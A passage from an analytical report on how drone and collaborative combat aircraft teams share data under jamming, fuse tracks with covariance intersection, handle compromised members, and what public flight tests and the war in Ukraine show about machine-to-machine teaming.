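Here C is the maximum data rate, B is the width of the radio band, S is the power of the received signal and N is the power of the noise, including any jamming. With a band of 1 megahertz and a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, the limit is 6.7 megabits per second. If a jammer makes the noise 100 times stronger, the limit falls to 1 megabit per second. If it makes the noise 1,000 times stronger, the limit falls to about 140 kilobits per second. In theory that is still twice what the four aircraft need for their tracks, though real radios fall short of the limit.

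Jamming also reduces range. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so if noise rises 100-fold, aircraft that could share data at 100 kilometres have to fly within 10 kilometres of each other to keep the same data rate.

Jamming adds delay because the radios have to resend lost messages. If half the messages are lost, each needs two attempts on average, and if nine in ten are lost, each needs ten. With one attempt every 0.2 seconds, ten attempts take two seconds, during which a fast jet flies 600 metres.

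### Getting by with a poor link

The aircraft can send less data. A partner that only needs a target's position on the map can use five of the 27 numbers in a track: two for the position and three for its errors. *Decentralized target tracking under partially known covariances and communication*, from Linköping University, covers both the choice of which part of an estimate to send and the danger of understating the errors. CODE's drones were also meant to send their commander recommendations to approve or reject, which take far less bandwidth than the data that a pilot, a sensor operator and a team of analysts would need.

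An aircraft can also stay mostly silent while it does what its partners expect. It calculates where they would predict it to be from its last message, and sends an update only when its real position differs from that prediction by more than, say, 200 metres. It might send almost nothing on a straight leg, but it still has to send a very short signal at regular intervals so that its partners don't count it as lost.

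Aircraft can also relay messages through another aircraft between them. Halving the distance gives each receiver four times as much signal power. But the relay has to resend every message, which doubles the time used on a shared channel, and losing the relay may cut the team in two. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes, based on a company account, a flight in which a V-BAT drone acted as the relay for several smaller Hornet drones while Shield AI's Hivemind software managed the formation.

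If a partner goes silent, the others can predict what it will do, but only for a short time. An aircraft flying straight at 300 metres per second that begins a 3 g turn will, after ten seconds, be about 1.5 kilometres from where a straight-line prediction puts it. If it turns round, it could be more than 25 kilometres from the predicted position after a minute.

An aircraft may be able to predict a partner's decisions for longer than it can predict the partner's position if both run the same software, because it can run the partner's decision rule on the information the partner probably has. The HIPC method, which held up well in the simulations above, relies on such predictions. Predicting decisions is much harder when the partner's software belongs to another company that won't share it.

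If all else fails, the aircraft follow the last plan they agreed on. Each stays in its sector or role until a set time, then flies to a meeting point where the radios should work again. But the aircraft may disagree about which plan was the last one. Suppose A sends a new plan and B confirms it. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived unless A acknowledges it, and then A doesn't know whether the acknowledgment arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and no number of confirmations over an unreliable link solves it. Designers can only make the disagreement less dangerous, for example by keeping each aircraft in its own altitude band under both plans so that they don't collide.

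### Counting the same evidence twice

When messages get through, the aircraft still have to combine their tracks correctly. Engineers describe the likely error of an estimate by its *variance*, the average of the squared error. A variance of 100 square metres means a typical error of 10 metres.

Suppose aircraft A and B each measure a target's position along one line, with a variance of 100 and independent errors. The rule for combining independent estimates adds the inverses of their variances:

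**1/P = 1/100 + 1/100, so P = 50**

When B combines A's measurement with its own, the typical error falls from 10 metres to about 7. B then sends the combined track back to A. If A treats it as new evidence and combines it with its own estimate, it gets a variance of 1/(1/100 + 1/50), or about 33. This is too low, because nobody has taken a third measurement and A has counted its own twice.

The result is also slightly worse than the track that B sent. It now gives A's measurement two thirds of the weight and B's one third, when the best mix is half and half, so its actual variance is 56. And the claimed variance keeps shrinking for as long as the two aircraft keep talking:

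| Message | Variance the receiver calculates | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B | 50 | 50 |
| 2. B to A | 33 | 56 |
| 3. A to B | 20 | 52 |
| 4. B to A | 12.5 | 53 |
| 5. A to B | 7.7 | 53 |

After five messages, B's software estimates the typical error at under 3 metres when it is really about 7. The underestimate matters most when the target turns. A new measurement with a variance of 100 should get a third of the weight when combined with a track whose variance is 50. Because B's software calculates the track's variance as 7.7, it gives the measurement only 7% of the weight, and B's track is slow to follow the turn.

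*Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms "rumor propagation" and "double counting" for treating repeated information as if it were new. Attaching to every track a list of the measurements behind it would prevent this, but the paper notes that such record-keeping can be cumbersome in large networks. A mesh network worsens the problem because it may deliver the same information by several routes. The problem can also arise when no information loops back to its sender. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, points out that estimates are also related if they rely on the same map or the same earlier assumptions. For example, two aircraft with the same error in their satellite navigation will agree on a target's position and both be wrong.

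### Covariance intersection

The usual safeguard is *covariance intersection*, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997. It combines two estimates without assuming anything about how their errors are related. For a single number, the formulas are:

**1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂**

**x/P = w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂**

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary combination gives each estimate full weight, but in this formula the two weights add up to 1, so evidence that appears in both estimates can't be counted more than once.

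When B sends its track back to A, the formula becomes w/100 + (1 − w)/50. The variance is smallest at w = 0, so A adopts B's track and the variance stays at 50, however many times they repeat the exchange.

The formula also gains nothing from evidence that really is independent. If A and B use it for their first exchange, the inverse of the combined variance is w/100 + (1 − w)/100, which equals 1/100 for any weight, so the variance stays at 100 despite the second measurement. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) makes the same point with two estimates of variance 1. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method is pessimistic because it treats all the data as totally correlated.

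In two dimensions the loss is usually smaller. Many radars measure distance better than direction. Suppose aircraft A and B look at a target from directions at right angles, so that A's variance is 25 from north to south and 400 from east to west, and B's is the reverse. Combining their estimates as if they were independent gives a variance of 23.5 in both directions. Covariance intersection gives 47, twice as much but still far below the 400 that each aircraft has in its poor direction.

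Funk and colleagues recover some of the loss by using a different weight for each part of the estimate where they know the errors in those parts are unrelated. In the radar example, this would take the north-south figure from A and the east-west figure from B, giving 25 in both directions. They tested the idea in a simulation with 16 agents and 20 targets. For the one agent whose results they report, the average error was 33% smaller than with ordinary covariance intersection. The ordinary method had given that agent's own estimate 87% of the weight and almost ignored the estimate from a less well-connected partner.

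Designers can also keep new measurements separate from information that has already circulated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests that robots send what each new measurement changed instead of their whole estimate, because these changes are closer to independent. *Decentralized State Estimation via a Hybrid of Consensus and Covariance intersection* (2016) handles the two kinds of information separately and reports better results than covariance intersection alone in networks that change shape and sometimes split. But covariance intersection is easier to use when the software comes from several firms. According to IEEE AESS's *Multi Sensor Fusion in Distributed Systems*, it works without changing how each aircraft produces its tracks.

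### One interface for several firms

Every supplier in the US Air Force's separate competition for CCA software has to follow government interface standards called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a consortium that includes the Air Force developed the standards, along with reference code and a kit for writing compliant software. FLYING Magazine's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin Labs is contributing a part that deals with faults and changed missions.

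A-GRA places a standard interface between mission autonomy and flight autonomy. If a pilot orders a CCA to patrol an area, the mission software turns the order into commands and passes them across the interface to the flight software, which carries them out. The flight software depends closely on the airframe, so the aircraft's maker supplies it. The mission software shouldn't have to be tailored to a particular airframe, and its developer can update it without changing the code that keeps the aircraft in the air.

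In February 2026 the Air Force tested both CCA prototypes with software from other firms. General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick and followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that the YFQ-44A completed a series of tests under Hivemind, then switched to Anduril's own Lattice software in the air and repeated them. The government owns the architecture and licenses the software from the firms, although Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) calls the programs "government-owned".

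These flights are good evidence that a CCA can fly with another company's mission software. They are weaker evidence that any program will work on any aircraft, because the Air Force had paired each outside firm with one design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that Hivemind had flown General Atomics' CCA only in simulation, though it had flown that company's older MQ-20 in actual flight.

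Claims about speed also need care. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) quotes an Air Force colonel who said that A-GRA had cut the time needed to replace a human operator's interface from four months to under five hours. The Air Force did this work in a laboratory. A Shield AI employee told Air & Space Forces Magazine that putting Hivemind on a new type of aircraft takes weeks.

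More importantly for machine teams, the February flights tested an interface inside one aircraft. Several CCAs flew in formation and practised air-combat tactics together in October 2026, but *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) credits Hivemind alone with coordinating them. That flight therefore provides little evidence about teams with mixed software.

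The US Army has worked more directly on getting different firms' machines to exchange messages. Military Times' *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (2026) describes Operation Jailbreak, in which the Army asked companies to break into one another's networks so that their machines could communicate. Fifty companies came to the first event in May, and seventy brought more than 150 pieces of technology to the second. The Army said afterwards that different vendors' systems could exchange data "seamlessly". So many firms needed a special event to get this far, which suggests that such exchange isn't yet routine.

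### Same message, different meaning

Even with a common format, two firms' bids may not be comparable, and their programs may act differently on other messages. For example, the role "support" could reasonably mean staying behind the leader to jam or flying ahead to draw fire, and one firm's software might do the first while another's does the second.

Priorities cause a subtler problem. Suppose two aircraft from different firms have the same list of targets to observe. T1 has priority 3, while T2 and T3, which are close together, each have priority 2. The agreed rule is that the second aircraft chooses first and the other takes what is left. Then the link fails, so each must work out the split alone.

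The first aircraft's software treats priorities as a strict order, so it predicts that the second aircraft will go to T1, the most important target. The first aircraft therefore sets off for T2 and T3. But the second aircraft's software adds priorities up. T2 and T3 are worth 4 together and T1 is worth 3, so the second aircraft also sets off for T2 and T3. Neither aircraft observes T1, although both had identical data and each followed its own rule correctly.

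The same problem affects the error estimates attached to tracks. If one firm's software reports a variance of 100 and another's reports the equivalent standard deviation of 10, a program that reads both as variances will trust the second track far too much. Covariance intersection doesn't prevent this, because it is guaranteed not to understate the error only when the variances it receives aren't understated.

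An air force could write stricter definitions. It could also test every firm's software in the same situations and compare how the programs behave. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that experiments with CCAs, has noted that A-GRA only sets a baseline and that the competing programs aren't the same or equally good. Choosing one main software supplier, as the Air Force plans to do, would reduce the problem within the first batch of CCAs, but the problem would return with later batches, allied aircraft and even older versions of the same program.

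### False messages and compromised aircraft

An enemy can try to send deceptive messages over the links instead of jamming them. The easiest such attack to stop is *spoofing*, in which an outsider sends messages that appear to come from a team member. Cryptographic signatures let each aircraft check who sent a message, and time stamps let it detect old messages that an enemy has recorded and resent.

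Signatures don't help when a genuine member sends false information. An enemy might have altered the aircraft's software or fed false signals to its satellite navigation receiver, so that it signs messages giving the wrong position. If the team divides tasks by auction, a compromised aircraft can bid far too high, win the most important task and leave it undone. If the team combines tracks by covariance intersection, the aircraft can claim a variance close to zero for a false track. When the quantity being estimated is a single number, the method uses only the estimate with the smallest variance, so the false track replaces everyone else's.

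Some of these lies are easy to catch. If an aircraft 100 kilometres from a target claims it can get there in a minute, the claim must be false. When several aircraft can see the same target, they can also use the median of their reports. If two of them put it 10.0 and 10.2 kilometres away and a third falsely reports 14, the average is 11.4 but the median is 10.2. This works as long as most of the reports are right. But in air combat, often only one aircraft can see the target, and a good decoy fools even the aircraft that accurately report what they sense.

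A compromised aircraft can also tell different partners different things. Suppose A tells B to attack and C to hold. When B and C compare orders, C says that A told it to hold. B can't tell whether A gave two different orders or C is lying. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signatures, a group needs at least **3f + 1** members to reach agreement when f of them may lie in this way. Four aircraft can therefore cope with one liar, and seven with two. With signatures, three aircraft are enough to cope with one liar, because C can show B the order that A signed.

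That result for three aircraft assumes that messages arrive within a known time, which a jammer can easily prevent. When delays are unpredictable, the group needs four aircraft to tolerate one that sends false messages, even if all of them sign their messages, and three of the four must give matching answers before the group can decide. If jamming cuts off two of the four, the other two can't safely reach a new decision. They have to wait or fall back on a plan agreed earlier.

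Agreement ensures only that the honest aircraft decide the same thing, and they may all agree on a decoy. The formula also assumes that the enemy controls at most f aircraft. If all four run the same software, one flaw could give the enemy control of them all. A team with software from several firms is less exposed to that risk, which is a reason to accept some of the difficulty of making different programs work together.

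## What have flight tests and wars shown so far?

Methods for dividing tasks and combining tracks have a much longer record in simulation than in the air. Announced flight tests usually involve two to six real aircraft and a simulated enemy. Most reports come from the organisation that ran the test or sold the software.

Many flight tests are *live-virtual*, meaning that real aircraft fly with or against simulated ones. A computer sends the real aircraft messages giving the positions of simulated aircraft and weapons, so a drone can react to twenty simulated missile launchers. This is a good way to test decisions, because the software on the real aircraft receives the same kind of message whether an object is real or simulated, but it is a poor test of sensors, since no radar has to pick a simulated fighter out of the clutter. It also makes headline numbers unreliable, because a test reported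 as having "thirty aircraft" may have used six real ones and simulated the rest.

### Perdix

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake in California. Each drone weighed about 300 grams and could fly for around twenty minutes. The US Department of Defense announced the test the following January and credited the drones with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing" (closing up when a drone drops out). William Roper, who ran the office behind the test, said that the swarm had no leader and that every drone communicated with every other. People on the ground gave tasks to the swarm as a whole.

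The Perdix test used a swarm of 103 real drones, far more than any test with larger aircraft. But the drones were identical, carried no weapons and faced no enemy, so the test showed little about how a few aircraft with different jobs would divide up an attack.

### CODE and the missing commander

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) came closer to that problem, as it aimed to have several drones find and attack moving targets under one human commander. In its second phase, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew RQ-23 Tigersharks, small propeller-driven drones, with software that controlled their direction, altitude, speed and sensors. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the work.

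The larger tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six live and 24 virtual aircraft. A human mission commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. The aircraft divided the objectives among themselves, searched for targets and "engaged" them, including some that appeared without warning. A simulated air-defence network protected the targets. Testers also cut off satellite navigation and communications for long periods, during which the aircraft continued without live human direction.

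In CODE's final demonstration, in February 2019, six real Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) reports four runs, in which the test team switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to see how the aircraft responded. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact with its operator went back to its last programmed mission. The CODE aircraft instead kept sharing information and changed their plan as new threats appeared.

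This test matches the definition of machine-to-machine teaming more clearly than any other public American test. A person set the goal, then lost contact, and the aircraft went on dividing the work. Despite the phrase "communications offline", DARPA also describes the aircraft as sharing information with "minimal communication", so the testers evidently cut the link to the commander more thoroughly than the links between the aircraft.

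The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that DARPA had in mind, and the test team scaled the simulated threats to match. It's hard to make a scaled test realistic for both the software and the radios. If the distances also shrink by a factor of ten, the software has a realistic amount of time to decide, but the radios work at a tenth of the range, where signals are a hundred times stronger. If the distances stay the same, the test is realistic for the radios, but the software has ten times as long to decide.

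DARPA's accounts also give no success rates. They omit how many targets the aircraft missed, how often two aircraft chose the same target, and how much worse the aircraft did once the commander was gone. Four runs would be too few to estimate such rates anyway.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's adviser on CODE described its tactics as "play-based", meaning that engineers write a set of plays and can add more for a new mission. The aircraft therefore adapted by choosing and combining tactics that people had prepared. The Navy took over the software in 2019.

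### Golden Horde

The same laboratory tried a similar approach with bombs in a programme called Golden Horde. A glide bomb is in the air for only a few minutes and can't come back, so a group has to choose its targets quickly. The laboratory fitted Small Diameter Bombs with radios and seekers. The bombs could choose only from prepared plays, within rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded before take-off.

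An F-16 released two of these bombs in the first test, in December 2020. According to the laboratory, they established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their rules ranked other targets above the jammer, so they jointly identified the two highest-priority targets. They hit neither target because they carried an incorrect software load and the new guidance commands never reached their steering system. Both flew to a fallback point chosen in advance.

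The bombs coordinated successfully, but an ordinary fault at a later step made the coordination useless. The test would have counted as a success if it had measured only whether the bombs agreed.

The laboratory released four bombs in February 2021 and six that May. It reported better results, including strikes timed to land together and a change of target in flight. But the Air Force never turned the bomb into a regular weapon. It dropped a parallel effort with decoy missiles and moved the work into a simulation called Colosseum, where developers could test collaborative software on digital copies of weapons.

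Also in 2021, two MQ-20 drones flew in coordination under Skyborg, a software programme that preceded the CCA. SlashGear's *What Is A Wingman Drone And How Does It Work* reports that they responded to commands and stayed inside set boundaries, but does not specify which decisions, if any, the drones coordinated directly with each other.

### From ACE to AIR

DARPA has approached air combat more slowly, starting with a single fighter. Its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme put AI agents in control of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an ordinary F-16, with safety pilots on board, but DARPA didn't announce who won.

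The conditions were also easier than in real combat. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the DARPA programme manager, told Aerospace America that the agents aboard the X-62A had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. The successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is supposed to remove that advantage. Its agents fly ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM, which connects the agents to the sensors and radios that human pilots use.

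The first AI-controlled VENOM flight took place in July 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and involved one aircraft. A test pilot on board took off, handed control to the software, took it back and landed. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch (DARPA, 2026), so the person was on the loop for the flying.

Valpiani described the stages ahead:

1. Basic dogfighting manoeuvres.
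2. One against one, first within visual range and then beyond it.
3. Two against two, where each agent has to communicate with a wingman, stay out of its way and share out targets and weapons.
4. Four against four, which takes a new human pilot perhaps one or two years to master.

At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare. Teaming begins only at the third stage, so as of July 2026 AIR had no evidence about it from flights. Valpiani's successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, told Shephard that the move from single aircraft to several was still the "planned evolution".

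The DARPA plan is slow, but unlike most company demonstrations, it provides a baseline by having an agent fight alone first. Testers will then be able to tell whether coordination adds anything by comparing two agents that work together with two that ignore each other.

### Target drones on patrol

Shield AI, one of the companies competing to supply the CCA's mission software, had flown a pair of jets earlier, in August 2024. They were Kratos Firejets, which are small target drones. Shield AI reported that they made coordinated manoeuvres, did all their computing on board and exchanged messages in the air. Its president, Brandon Tseng, said that the company flew only two because of its budget and test objectives, and that "it could have been 4, 8, 16, 32". The flight was no evidence that the radios could handle that many aircraft, even if the algorithm may well do so, because two aircraft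 have one link between them and 32 have 496 possible links.

In a US Navy test on 11 December 2025, off the Californian coast at Point Mugu, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two real BQM-177As, which are fast jet-powered target drones. According to the Navy's account in Southern Maryland News Net, a virtual F/A-18 led the mission and directed the two drones to defend patrol positions. When two simulated intruders tried to enter those areas, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking". Testers usually call an aircraft "virtual" when a person flies it in a simulator, so a human probably gave the orders, though the Navy didn't specify this in its account.

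Shield AI (2026) calls the response "coordinated defensive behaviors", which may be right, but the drones could have done everything reported without much coordination. With two drones and two intruders, each drone could have guarded its own position and ignored the other drone. Sending both intruders towards one position would have been a better test, because the drone at the other position would then have had to decide whether to leave it and help.

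The Navy had more modest aims. Veronica Wesson, one of its team leads, described the flight as the Navy's first with a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight. The Navy also wanted to test its version of the A-GRA software interfaces. The whole effort took 16 months, and the result was reasonable for an early integration test with cheap stand-in aircraft.

### An F-22 pilot gives the orders

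In the US Air Force's best-documented CCA flights, a pilot directs the drones. Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo* describes a simulated air battle in 2025 in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an Anduril YFQ-44A drone in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026), citing the Air Force's announcement, reports that the pilot acted as a "quarterback", giving high-level directives that the drone's software interpreted and carried out. The test involved only one drone, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The combat tasks were simulated. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force didn't disclose the tasks, the drone's manoeuvres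 or whose software it used. Shield AI later said that the software was Hivemind.

This flight used only one drone, so it involved human-machine teaming but no teaming between machines. It still matters for machine teams because a pilot who can give one drone a goal instead of a heading might later give the same goal to four. The flight provides no evidence about how the four would divide the work.

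The same is true of the weapons test in July, when a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Bennet (2026) explains in *Air Force Fires AIM-120 From YFQ-44A in Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program Milestone* that the Air Force first flew the aircraft with inert weapons, then checked in simulation that the data link carried an operator's commands accurately. Firing at a digital target tests the release, the link and the early flight, but not whether the missile would have hit a manoeuvring aircraft.

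Also in July, the Air Force unit that experiments with CCAs flew them alongside crewed aircraft during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the service's operational test centre observed the flying and can use such exercises to collect data for fielding decisions. That's encouraging because the centre evaluates equipment for the people who will fight with it, and neither the company nor the programme office writes its reports.

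### The formation flight of 26 October

The February 2026 flight of Hivemind on a YFQ-44A covered in-flight mission updates and "initial operational behaviors", according to Taylor (2026) in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*. In June, Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract to implement behaviours for several aircraft working together under human supervision, so teamwork between CCAs still had to be developed in mid-2026.

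Shield AI says that on 26 October several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes the company as calling the tactics "collaborative" and counting this flight and the F-22 test as two firsts in three weeks. The company's statement said "multiple" aircraft, meaning at least two, but as UA.News points out, it gave neither the exact number nor the model. They were probably YFQ-44As, because that was the CCA Hivemind had already flown on.

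The Air Force doesn't appear to have confirmed the flight publicly, but there's no particular reason to doubt that it happened, since a company that depends on Air Force contracts would be foolish to invent a test with the Air Force's aircraft. It's unclear how much the aircraft decided. To fly in formation, each aircraft has to locate the others and keep its place, which is useful but doesn't involve dividing tasks. A tactic beyond visual range might involve much more. For example, one aircraft might turn away after firing while another takes over tracking the target. But a handover that an engineer scripted before take-off would look the same as one that the aircraft arranged in flight.

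This also explains how CCAs could fly team tactics in October when AIR had flown only one aircraft in July. Carrying out a tactic correctly is much easier than choosing the right one against an opponent who is trying to win. AIR aims to develop the ability to choose tactics, with real sensors and, eventually, deception.

### Emerald Flag

The next large test is Emerald Flag, an exercise the Air Force has run from Eglin since 2020, mostly to try out airborne networks. On 3 December 2026 an Air Force spokesperson confirmed that CCAs had left Creech for the exercise, Báo Mới's *UAV trợ chiến Mỹ tự bay gần 2.900 km* reports. Flight trackers showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s. In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the CCA unit said it had not yet flown the aircraft in a large exercise "for real", according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*.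 The aircraft had only just reached Florida in early December, so there are no results yet.

The four drones, which can't refuel in the air, flew about 1,785 miles (1,550 nautical miles). Half that distance is 775 nautical miles, which fits their published combat radius of more than 700 nautical miles. Crewed aircraft probably escorted them across the country.

According to La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026), the exercise will include the first live demonstration of a complete kill chain with CCAs. F-16s, F-22s and F-35s will fly with the drones against simulated threats. A human will authorise the attack where required.

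In that plan, a pilot or another authorised operator may choose whether a crewed fighter or a drone attacks. If so, even a perfect result would mostly be evidence about human-machine teaming. It would be evidence about machine-to-machine teaming only if the drones also coordinated some actions without human direction, such as which of them keeps its radar on, and the Air Force published the results of that coordination.

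### China, Turkey, Australia and Europe

China's best-known demonstrations come from state companies and state media. In 2017 the China Electronics Technology Group reported flying 119 small fixed-wing drones as a swarm, slightly more than Perdix. In 2020 it showed drones launching in quick succession from tubes on a truck. The launches were clearly real, but they don't show that the drones exchanged messages. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several types of uncrewed jet on trucks. This is evidence that it is building such aircraft, but not that they can fly as a team.

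Better evidence of Chinese skill comes from a Zhejiang University experiment, published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, in which ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest. The drones did their own sensing and computing, and each broadcast its planned path so that the others could avoid it. The paper explains the method in enough detail for other laboratories to check it, which no air force has done for a combat drone. Flying small drones through a forest is still far from flying jets under jamming.

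The Turkish drone maker Baykar reported in December 2025 that two of its Kızılelma uncrewed fighters had flown in close formation autonomously. A month earlier, a single Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. Baykar hasn't demonstrated two aircraft dividing an attack between them.

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, has more practice with crewed aircraft than most drones. In 2025 an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft controlled two real MQ-28s and a simulated third against an airborne target. Later that year an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile after the E-7A crew authorised the shot. In June 2026 the MQ-28 joined Valiant Shield, a large American exercise in the Pacific, where it flew alongside F-35s, F-15EXs and other aircraft, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*.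 Boeing calls this human-machine teaming, and its accounts don't describe MQ-28s reassigning tasks among themselves.

In Europe, Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter in 2025, including against a real Gripen beyond visual range. This is roughly what AIR hopes to achieve in its one-against-one flights, and it too involved only one AI-flown aircraft. The European claims about teams come mostly from Shield AI and Destinus, which makes a small interceptor drone called the Hornet. After tests at Segovia in Spain, Shield AI (2026) announced "autonomous collaborative strike capabilities". The functions it lists include following the terrain, accepting a new target in flight and making the final attack manoeuvre on an operator's command, all of which one drone could do alone. Coordinated strikes by several drones are planned for the next phase, in Ukraine.

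The same companies' test in Oklahoma, where a V-BAT relayed messages to Hornets, may have gone further. РБК-Україна's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* reports that people loaded only a general plan before take-off, and that Hivemind then changed the drones' courses and redistributed targets without human intervention. That would be machine-to-machine teaming by any definition. But the report repeats an account from Defence Blog, which relied on the company, and it describes "enemy" jamming at a test in Oklahoma, so some details were probably exaggerated as the story was passed on.

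In a clearer case from Taiwan, Shield AI (2026) and the state weapons institute, NCSIST, reported in August that three Mighty Hornet III drones had carried out a coordinated search of a wide area. All three were real aircraft, not simulated ones. Searching is a sensible first task because drones can usefully divide an area without anyone having to decide whether to use weapons.

### What Ukraine's drones do together

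Russia and Ukraine launch far more drones than have flown at any test range, but very few of those drones coordinate with one another. In September 2025 Russia sent more than 800 drones at Ukraine in one night, mostly Shahed-type attack drones and cheaper decoys. Planners on the ground choose the routes and timing before launch so that the drones arrive together and overload the defences.

If ten such drones set out for ten different targets and the defenders shoot down five, the survivors hit their own five targets, whether or not those are the most important. Machine-to-machine teaming would let the drones reassign targets in flight, so the five survivors could go for the five most important ones if they had enough fuel and time to change course. Ukrainian specialists have found mesh radios in some Shahed-type drones. The radios would be a first step towards reassigning targets, but on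 their own they only extend the operator's reach.

The drones in Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 apparently did not coordinate with each other, though people often call that operation a swarm too. It did need very good coordination among the people involved. Ukrainian agents had hidden 117 small drones in lorries near the bases, and according to President Zelensky, each drone had its own operator.

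The best-documented exception is software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used it in combat more than a hundred times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two that dropped small bombs. People chose the target area and decided whether to attack. The drones then coordinated the timing of their strikes with each other. The unit needed three people for such a mission instead of nine.

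This is machine-to-machine teaming in a war, but it is more modest than the word "swarm" suggests. It still takes three people to field three drones. The drones jointly decide which one drops first and when, which is about the simplest decision a team can make, and that is probably part of why the teaming worked in combat. The evidence comes from the company and a unit that uses its product, and there is no published comparison of how many targets the unit hit with and without the software.

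Russia may have something similar. In 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, described small groups of Russian V2U attack drones with brightly coloured wings, perhaps so that the drones could recognise one another by camera. If he is right, they could stay together without a radio link that could be jammed, but that wouldn't show that they divide targets among themselves.

Claims about earlier wars have less evidence. Israel's army said it used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to find and attack militants, but released little about which decisions were automated. United Nations investigators wrote the same year that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator. Their claim was about each drone's autonomy and doesn't show that the drones worked as a team.

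### The main cases compared

| Case | Real uncrewed or AI-flown aircraft | Settled among themselves | Human's part | Simulated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | Formation, closing gaps | Gave the swarm tasks | Nothing announced | US Department of Defense |
| CODE, 2018 | Up to 6 | Tasks, search, tactics | Set objectives, then lost contact | Up to 24 aircraft, air defences | DARPA |
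| CODE finale, 2019 | 6 | Responses to new targets and threats | Set objectives, then lost contact | Up to 14 aircraft, targets, threats | DARPA |
| Golden Horde, 2020–21 | 2, 4 and 6 bombs | Choice of targets, timing | Loaded rules and plays | Not clear | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| BQM-177A, December 2025 | 2 | Not clear | Probably gave orders from a simulator | F/A-18, two intruders | US Navy, Shield AI |
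| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | 1 | Nothing | Took off, supervised on board, landed | Not clear | DARPA |
| Mighty Hornet III, August 2026 | 3 | Coordinated search; details not clear | Not clear | Nothing announced | Shield AI, NCSIST |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | 1 | Nothing | Gave high-level orders from the F-22 | Combat tasks | US Air Force |
| CCA formation, 26 October 2026 | At least 2 | Formation; division of roles not clear | Not clear | Not clear | Shield AI |
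| Swarmer in Ukraine, 2025 | Usually 3 | When each strikes | Chose the area, decided on the attack | Nothing | The Wall Street Journal |

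## How can a team of machines fail when each machine works?

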